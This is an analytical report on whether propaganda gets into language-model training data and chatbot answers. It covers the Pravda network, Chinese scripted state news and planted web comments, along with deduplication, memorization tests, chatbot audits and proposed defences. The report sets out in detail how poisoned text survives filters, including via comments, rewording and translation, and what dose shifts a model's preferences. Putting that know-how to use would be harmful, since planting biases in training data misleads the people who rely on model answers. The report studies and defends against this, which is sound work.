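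The widely repeated figure of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 is a projection from early 2025. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites for 48 hours each, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample, so another sample could have given a very different total. The American Sunlight Project thinks its estimate is too low because the sample did not include the American site, which posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

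But 3.6 million is probably too high for 2024. In April 2025, DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* reported a total of 3.7 million articles for the network, in a dataset with country sites going back to the summer of 2023. Pulse-Z, a European news site, reports that the research group ISD estimated the network's output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or about 2.2 million for the year, with a later peak of 23,000 a day.

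### How much of the output is identical

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of the network's output is identical. The American Sunlight Project found that identical content was "frequently copied" from site to site, and shows the same stories on the pages aimed at North Korea and Syria, but gives no percentage. DFRLab and its Finnish partner CheckFirst mapped which sites link to one another as language versions of the same page, but that doesn't give the share of identical text either. CheckFirst's dataset is public and updates every hour, so anyone with the full texts could measure the share by running MinHash on them.

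The network publishes a constant stream of different items, each with some number of copies, rather than one statement on 10,000 pages as in the example. In DFRLab's count, the five most-cited news outlets accounted for about 437,000 articles, or 12% of the total, and the most-cited Telegram channel for another 53,600. If deduplication reduced every item to a single copy, a very large number of different texts with similar messages would remain. Even a campaign that writes nothing of its own can supply variety by republishing different texts from its sources.

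Copies within one language should be easy to remove. Most of the sites now have an English version, so one English text can appear on dozens of subdomains. The misspelling "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of emerging economies, recurs across the network, which suggests that one translation system produces much of the text and that copies in the same language have nearly the same wording. The sites also share a design, so leftover menu text would make copies easier to match. It could also cause false matches between short posts about different subjects, and deduplication would then remove posts that aren't copies.

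The American Sunlight Project notes that it is not publicly known whether developers would try to avoid such duplicates. Published pipelines show that many developers do try, but not how well their software handles these sites.

### Why translations escape text matching

Hashing, suffix arrays and MinHash all depend on shared wording, and a translation shares almost none with the original. The sentence "police say the road is closed" has four three-word shingles. Its French translation, "la police dit que la route est fermée", has six. None of them match, so the Jaccard similarity is zero, even though both sentences contain the word "police". A Russian translation wouldn't share even that word, because Russian uses a different alphabet.

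*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) shows this with real propaganda by comparing the 100 most common three-word sequences in several Telegram channels. Rybar, which publishes in Russian, had close to zero overlap with the English-language channels, and the paper describes the overlap between the two languages as "structurally zero".

Many pipelines don't compare documents across languages. The Olmo pipeline removed non-English pages before looking for copies, and the FineWeb2 pipeline looked for copies only within each language.

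Multilingual embeddings can match a translation to its original. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) used them to follow stories between Russian news sites and 2.48 million Telegram messages by comparing the texts paragraph by paragraph. A developer could use the same approach for deduplication, though most published pipelines compare only wording.

If the Pravda network posted one item in 40 languages and showed the English version on 80 sites, removing near-duplicates within each language would reduce the 80 English pages to one and leave the other 39 versions in place. But if the rates that Gaber and colleagues measured apply, those 39 translations would improve a model's answers in English only about as much as 0.4 to 2.3 more English texts. Translating an item therefore gets it into many languages but adds little to its effect in any one of them.

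A single text may have more influence in a language with little other material. Some developers, such as NVIDIA, translate foreign-language pages into English, which could turn several versions of one item back into differently worded English texts. Rough machine translation makes these texts less likely to pass the quality filters.

### From the archive to the model

The most direct evidence on training comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026. DFRLab first searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's main English site. The whole archive held 37 such pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a list of pages that makes it easy for a crawler to find them all.

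This thousandfold rise started from very few pages. Even if all 40,000 pages were in one snapshot of 2.2 billion, they would make up one page in 55,000. The English site had published 257,800 articles by April 2025, so the archive held less than a sixth of them. If the captures survived at the same rate as the documents in Olmo 3's collection, about one in 80, some 500 would reach a model. The rate for English pages is probably higher, because that collection initially included many other languages, but pages from a site full of machine translations might survive less often than average.

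DFRLab expects that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The count of captures doesn't support such a strong forecast. The 250-document experiment, which the audit also cites, doesn't either, because it tested a rare trigger phrase rather than opinions.

DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorized any propaganda. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model wrote the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers could not test the Pravda network itself and used older material instead.

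DFRLab tested the model on an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a long-standing Kremlin falsehood. Common Crawl had captured the article at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word. DFRLab also tested text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a separate Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had captured nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its text.

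### Reading the two tests

The 17 captures that succeeded were all of one article, while the 10,000 that failed were spread over everything on a site. If that site had 2,000 articles, each would have about five captures. The results are therefore compatible with the ordinary rule that models reproduce the text they trained on most often.

Captures are also not training copies. DFRLab thinks the RT article was memorized because Common Crawl had indexed it so heavily, but this explanation fits poorly with what Meta has published. If all 17 captures came from one address, Meta's address matching for Llama 3 would have left a single copy. Common Crawl releases about one snapshot a month at most, so some snapshots must have held the article more than once, perhaps at different addresses. That does happen with RT. *Temporally Stable Multilayer Network Embeddings* (2023) describes how RT's German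 edition ran at two addresses with the same content, one of them reachable inside the European Union despite the block on RT. But Meta also removed near-duplicates, which should have caught most copies of that kind. (A pipeline that matches only within each snapshot could have kept several.)

A likelier explanation is that other websites carried the text. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) searched from within the EU for RT articles and found more than 3,019 links, on 316 domains, to identical or nearly identical text. These sites had their own addresses and usually their own templates, so some copies could have survived deduplication. Other articles may also have quoted the same passages. Model size also matters, since larger models memorize text from fewer copies. DFRLab gives no count of outside copies for the biolabs article, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed.

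Reliable Russian News may have had less help from other sites, and filters may have removed much of it. *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (2023), which calls the site Recent Reliable News, found that its language differed from that of reputable media. The operators left stray Cyrillic letters in some articles and backdated many translations. A quality classifier could well have given such pages low scores, in which case the failure is better evidence about filtering than about deduplication.

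A third test is closer to the example of the mass-published statement. In March 2023, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN sent out a press release about a documentary through the distribution service PR Newswire. Llama reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab doesn't say how many sites had carried the release, but the result suggests that a widely distributed text can sometimes get through a large developer's deduplication and be memorized. This is evidence against the strongest form of the common argument, that copying achieves nothing.

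All these results come from one model, which DFRLab describes as about two generations behind the leading systems. Newer models might reproduce more. A post on the blog solomonmg reports that current models complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often than models from 2023 and 2024 did. But developers' filters have also changed since then, and some may now exclude known propaganda sites.

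The failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News also doesn't show that the site had no influence, because a text can affect a model without the model being able to recite it. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found that models that look neutral on standard tests can still lean consistently towards one side in their answers about the war in Ukraine, though this doesn't show which texts caused the lean. The RT result doesn't show that Llama would present the biolabs story as true, since DFRLab tested only recitation.

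### Training and live search

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda article that was never in its training data. When a user asks about a recent event, the chatbot's software queries a search engine and copies text from some of the results into the model's input, and the model writes an answer based on that text. This process doesn't change the model's parameters. A page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon, and a single copy is enough if the search engine ranks it highly.

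Deduplication of training data plays no part in this. A company can block a site from its search results immediately, but removing a text's influence from a trained model is much harder. Shortly before Latvia's election in October 2026, Claude almost completely stopped citing two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on Propastop, an Estonian blog about propaganda. Such an abrupt change points to a new search setting or filter.

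Public discussion often confuses text in a chatbot's training data with text the chatbot looks up when answering. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* treats a test of chatbot answers as evidence that Pravda articles had entered the training data of major chatbots. They may have, but an answer based on a page the chatbot had just looked up would look the same to the person asking.

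Wikipedia is a less direct route into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from March 2025, found 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in the English one. A link doesn't copy an article's text into Wikipedia, but an editor who relies on the article restates its claim in a new sentence, which text matching would not connect to the original. Because the claim is reworded and many developers train on Wikipedia, this may be one of the better ways for a campaign built on copying to get its claims into a model.

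### Four audits of chatbot answers

Four audits have measured how often chatbots pass on Kremlin material, with very different results. The first is by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and the AI Incident Database carries its text. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, is partly a reply to NewsGuard. A NATO research centre in Riga sponsored *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit.

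| Audit | Size and questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread | Chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 416 responses from 4 chatbots to 13 prompts about Kremlin claims | 5% supported a false claim, 8% referred to a Pravda site |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 responses from 4 assistants about Latvia's election | 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence |
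| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 responses from 5 models to 6,000 questions | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |

The choice of questions explains much of the spread. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have pushed. Alyukov and colleagues criticize it for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They reused five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 160 of their 416 responses. Only 21 of the 416 supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had come from those five prompts, the rate would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. However, the two studies did not test all the same chatbots, and companies may have reacted to the publicity in between.

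All 34 responses that referred to a Pravda site came from narrow prompts, such as ones about supposed laboratories in Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when there is little else to find, and that deliberate grooming is not the main cause. These results are reasonable evidence about search but weaker evidence about training, because a link only shows which page a chatbot fetched, and a model that absorbed a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything.

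Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also studied search. They attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants find their sources, and note that the rates did not rise before the election. Assistants differed widely on the same questions. Propastop reports that 57.5% of Gemini's Russian answers cited a source linked to a hostile state, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's search service. Most answers to factual questions were accurate, so citing such a source does not mean the answer was false. The study did not fully investigate whether propaganda had reached the models' training data.

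It found that the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile sources. Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and other openly Russian institutions were cited far more often, and the most-cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language news site in Latvia. The network had millions of pages, yet the assistants seldom cited them. This gives no sign that copying succeeds in search, but it doesn't prove that copying fails, because companies may have blocked the network's sites after the earlier reports.

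Greene and Shapiro come closest to setting a limit on the effect of training. They automatically generated questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and the ordinary questions produced a lower share of aligned answers. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. Fewer than one answer in ten was aligned, even with the combined effect of training and whatever the models found online. That is hard to reconcile with a large effect from the Pravda network. There could still be a small effect, and later training may have masked or corrected a leaning in the base model.

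Other results from 2026 also depend on the topic. In a joint test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries above search results did worse. GDI's much higher rate came from topics it had chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage.

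FDD (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, counted citations because the effect of propaganda on training is so hard to measure. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to turn search off and test models trained before and after a story first appeared on the same questions. They would also need a comparable story that the network had not copied, since a newer model will have been trained on more text about the war from every side.

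## Campaigns that spread one message through many texts

Two studies from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of training, because the researchers trained models on the text and compared them with models not trained on it. One covers news articles written by the Chinese state and printed in newspapers across the country. The other covers short promotional comments on unrelated web pages.

### Scripted news in China

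*The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025) defines scripted propaganda as "lightly adapted" government articles that newspapers are forced to reprint. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from SCCEI at Stanford University, the researchers identified it by looking for similar articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers, and checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. In Communist Party newspapers, scripted articles rose from 6.1% of all articles in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. On front pages they rose from 6.7% to 20.3% by 2021, and newspapers increasingly printed them word for word.

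Each script is therefore a small copying campaign. The texts vary because new scripts keep appearing, on subjects from diplomacy to heavy rain, and because editors and other websites make changes.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared each document in the Chinese part of CulturaX with scripted newspaper articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. About 3.1 million of the 189.5 million documents (1.64%) matched, while about 0.04% came from Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and peaked at 24% for those with keywords about the Party's plenums.

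*CulturaX* reports that its developers had already removed near-duplicates in each language, using MinHash with five-word shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, and had then removed repeated web addresses. MinHash reduced the number of Chinese documents from 258.4 million to 222.4 million, and address matching reduced it to 218.6 million, somewhat more than Waight and colleagues count. The MinHash pass covered text from dozens of crawl snapshots together, so it should have removed most repeated captures of unchanged pages. Relatively few of the 3.1 million matching documents can therefore be near-identical to one another.

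### What counted as a match

The search for state media used a much looser standard than deduplication. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page that accompanies the study, a document matched if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of any state article. If two documents have *a* and *b* shingles, share *s* of them and repeat none, their cosine similarity is *s*/√(*ab*). For documents of equal length, a cosine of 0.2 means that they share a fifth of their shingles, which gives a Jaccard similarity (J) of only 0.11. A J of 0.8 requires them to share 89%. The difference is even larger for excerpts, as these calculated values for a 600-word article show:

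| Version of the article | Cosine | J | Counts as state media | Near-duplicate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-word footer added | 0.98 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Last third cut | 0.82 | 0.66 | Yes | No |
| 5% of words replaced at random | 0.77 | 0.63 | Yes | No |
| One word in four replaced at random | 0.24 | 0.13 | Yes | No |
| One 28-word sentence on its own | 0.20 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| Full paraphrase | Near 0 | Near 0 | No | No |

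So if a newspaper cuts the last third of a script, CulturaX's pipeline would probably keep the shortened version, and the search would count it. The search would also count a short post that quotes a script to criticise it, but would miss an article that makes the same points in new words. As a measure of the state's message, 1.64% could therefore be too high or too low.

Most of the matching text had spread beyond official sites. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a developer who blocked official domains would evidently leave most of this text in place. That 12% would be about 0.2% of all the Chinese documents. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found the same share by counting pages from state media outlets' own domains in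 the Chinese part of FineWeb2. The two counts cover different corpora and different lists of sites, so the close agreement is partly luck.

### Training a model on state news

Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They used three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other articles from state-controlled media, and general web text from CulturaX. They then asked questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

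After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the retrained model called it "a democratic country", according to the research team's article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

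Propaganda accounts for only part of the rise from 50% to 80%. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted state media, but general web text had an effect too, so some of the change came from training on more Chinese. General web text isn't a neutral comparison, because at CulturaX's average rate about 100 of every 6,400 documents would match state media. The score measures how often an answer was more favourable but not by how much, so a slight, consistent shift could produce a high figure.

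The extra training was far more concentrated than ordinary pretraining because every document was of the same kind. The model also trained on these documents last, and Good Authority cautions that recent documents influence a model more. However, the comparison model had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers. This implies that the retrained models went through it too, and that the effect lasted.

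This experiment doesn't separate the effect of copying from that of variety. Scripted and unscripted articles differ in content and probably also in how often their wording recurs. Scripted news could have had the larger effect because it praises the government more, repeats stock phrases, or both.

The match rate in CulturaX isn't enough to answer the question either, because a million matching documents could come from a hundred scripts or a hundred thousand. Anyone with the list of scripts could count the matches for each one.

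### Text that is missing

Unlike an ordinary publisher, China's government can also limit what everyone else writes. Good Authority notes that a ban on criticism leaves less criticism in the training data. A model may therefore favour a government both because favourable texts are plentiful and because opposing ones are missing. The Llama experiment shows that adding favourable text has an effect of its own, but it does not show how much of the bias in commercial models comes from each cause.

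Opposing text can also disappear when its publishers block crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues sorted English state media pages by whether the outlet is editorially independent, like the BBC, or state-controlled. The state-controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking crawlers, which cut their pages several-fold, while the number of pages from state-controlled outlets changed far less. State media of both kinds made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025.

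State media's share of web pages is much higher in some smaller languages. In FineWeb2, it is 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian, and more than half of these state media pages come from controlled outlets.

### Results with current models

The published study tested commercial models that are now out of date. In one part, nine people compared answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question was asked in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the rate was no different from chance.

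Messing, one of the researchers, led a replication on ten models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in its own language compared with English (a correlation of −0.89).

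A correlation across countries cannot show what caused the pattern. Companies' later training could affect languages differently, and a model's answers may vary with the likely readers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China in both languages, which may reflect its developer's choices as much as its web data. Judging by its published summaries, the replication did not repeat the Llama experiment on a newer model, so the causal evidence still comes from a 2023 model.

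The researchers also gave models the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive phrases, 1,000 from state media and 1,000 from general web text. The older models completed 3% to 10% of the state media phrases. *Memorization Evidence* describes changes in the test that may explain part of the newer models' higher rates. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write 256 tokens instead of 64. A completion could also count even if almost 40% of its characters differed from the original.

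These phrases were only 20 words long, and the researchers chose them because they were typical of state media. Many are therefore probably stock phrases that, like slogans, still recur in otherwise different articles after deduplication. This is the only part of the Chinese evidence that clearly favours repetition, and it concerns remembering words rather than holding opinions.

### Comments on other people's pages

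Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a short comment planted on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They replaced existing comments in saved pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot, without planting anything on live websites, and ran the edited pages through Olmo 3's filters.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
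|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the comments that extraction had kept. Overall, about one attempt in 750 would succeed. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so whether a comment survived depended mostly on the page around it.

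The estimate is probably too high for a real campaign. It treats every page with comments as open to new ones, but in a larger count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of these pages allowed comments without an account. Restricting the estimate to those pages would lower it to about 0.03%, and moderation would lower it further. The estimate also depends on one developer's filters. The team also examined more than a million automated advertising slots in saved pages and found no text advertisements, so buying ordinary web advertising would not get a message into this kind of training data.

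### Why deduplication made no difference

Removing duplicate documents did not change the comments' survival rate. Graf and colleagues give no reason, but the other text on each page probably kept the pages from matching, as different site templates can for identical articles. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words. If the same 37-word comment appears on two pages that each have 600 words of their own, the pages share 33 of 1,233 distinct shingles, so J is about 0.03. With FineWeb's settings, the chance of a match is about four in a trillion. Even identical comments would therefore survive, as would slogans repeated in separately written articles.

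The simulation may also have been too small to reveal an effect. Only about 6,200 of the 181,857 sampled pages had comments, and all of them came from one snapshot, so there were few duplicates to find. Matching passages or lines could remove some identical comments.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text survives when a developer has a language model rewrite the pages. They used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. A claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 pages, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore protects well against the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but much less well against an ordinary opinion.

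### How planted preferences fade

Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these into ordinary web text and pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

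The table gives the change in percentage points compared with a model of the same size that had trained on no planted text.

| Model size | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After instruction tuning, 0.001% planted | After instruction tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
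| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In the largest base model, even the smallest dose raised the preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. Instruction tuning on conversations without planted text then removed most of the gain. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%. Each pair of brands had 20 test items, so the remaining two or three points could largely be chance. After tuning, a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference. When the team planted the same kind of text without labels marking the question and answer, the largest model's preference shifted by 18.2 points before tuning and −0.3 points after.

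Preferences may not always fade, though. Tice and colleagues produced a tendency to act well that lasted through later training. Their documents made up about 1% of the training data, ten times the highest share tested here, and were about the behaviour of AI assistants themselves. Later training may also have left some brand preference that this test could not detect. A model with 1.3 billion parameters is very small by current standards, so the trend with size may not continue.

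### Forty texts, repeated many times

Like the Chinese study, this experiment didn't compare repetition with variety. But it involved more repetition than readers might expect from the description of a comment campaign, because each model trained on only 40 written pairs for its two brands.

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per text, that is about 10,000 planted texts, so each of the 40 distinct texts would have appeared about 260 times. At the highest dose, each would have appeared about 26,000 times. The test items were pairs the model had not trained on, and they often gave other reasons for preferring the brand. Repeating a few dozen short texts can therefore change what a base model prefers, as well as what it can recite. This counts against a strong reading of the second premise, that repetition teaches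 little more than a single document would. No one trained a model on 10,000 different texts, which might have worked better still.

The lowest dose may also have affected small models less because they trained on fewer planted texts. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 20 times as many planted texts as the smallest. Its bigger shift could come from its size, the larger number of texts, or both.

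### Proposed defences

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare snapshots of the same page to flag newly added user text. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that detect repetitive comments.

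Most of these measures depend on where text came from rather than its wording, so they could work equally well against identical and reworded comments. Removing all comments would be simplest, but it would also discard useful discussion, such as readers' corrections to an article. None of the measures would do much about scripted news, which newspapers publish as their own articles.

### Comparison with pure copying

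The evidence on copying and on the two other kinds of campaign comes from different models and tests, so the sizes of the effects below cannot be compared directly.

| | One long text copied to many sites | Scripted news | Planted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | One copy to a few dozen in most published pipelines, if extraction is clean | 3.1 million matching documents after near-duplicate removal | About 0.13% of attempts |
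| Measured effect | Recitation of some widely carried texts | More favourable answers in nearly 80% of comparisons, after concentrated training | 11 to 19 points in the largest base model, 2 to 3 after instruction tuning |
| Cost | Hosting and software | Years of control over a national press | About 750 attempts for each surviving comment |

Both campaigns survive better than pure copying if the publisher can reach many pages. Scripted news survives as new articles, cuts and excerpts, and comments survive as part of their host pages. A single article can also gain copies just by staying online. In FineWeb, which removes duplicates only within each snapshot, Li, Haider and colleagues found 79 million English state media articles but only 21 million distinct addresses, or almost four copies per address. In FineWeb2, which removes duplicates across all snapshots, 39 million articles had 37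 million addresses.

The effects are harder to rank. Nobody has trained a model on the Pravda network's articles as Waight and colleagues did with scripted news, which is partly why no effect on opinion has been measured. The Llama result is the largest, but it came under the most favourable conditions: a small model, one subject and no competing text.

Neither study gives a cost in money. Graf and colleagues calculate that getting 250 comments into training data would take between 100,000 and a million attempts, but the figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' experiment on rare triggers. Changing a preference would take many more comments if the dose has to grow with the corpus. Even the lowest dose would be about 59 million tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, or 1.2 million surviving comments. At the estimated survival rates, someone would have to get about 30 million comments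 onto web pages, and instruction tuning might then remove the effect.

The Chinese state can require newspapers to carry an article, which other sites then spread without further effort by the state. A company or a small group of writers could use a language model to produce as many different articles, but it could not make hundreds of established newspapers print them or stop others from publishing the opposite view.
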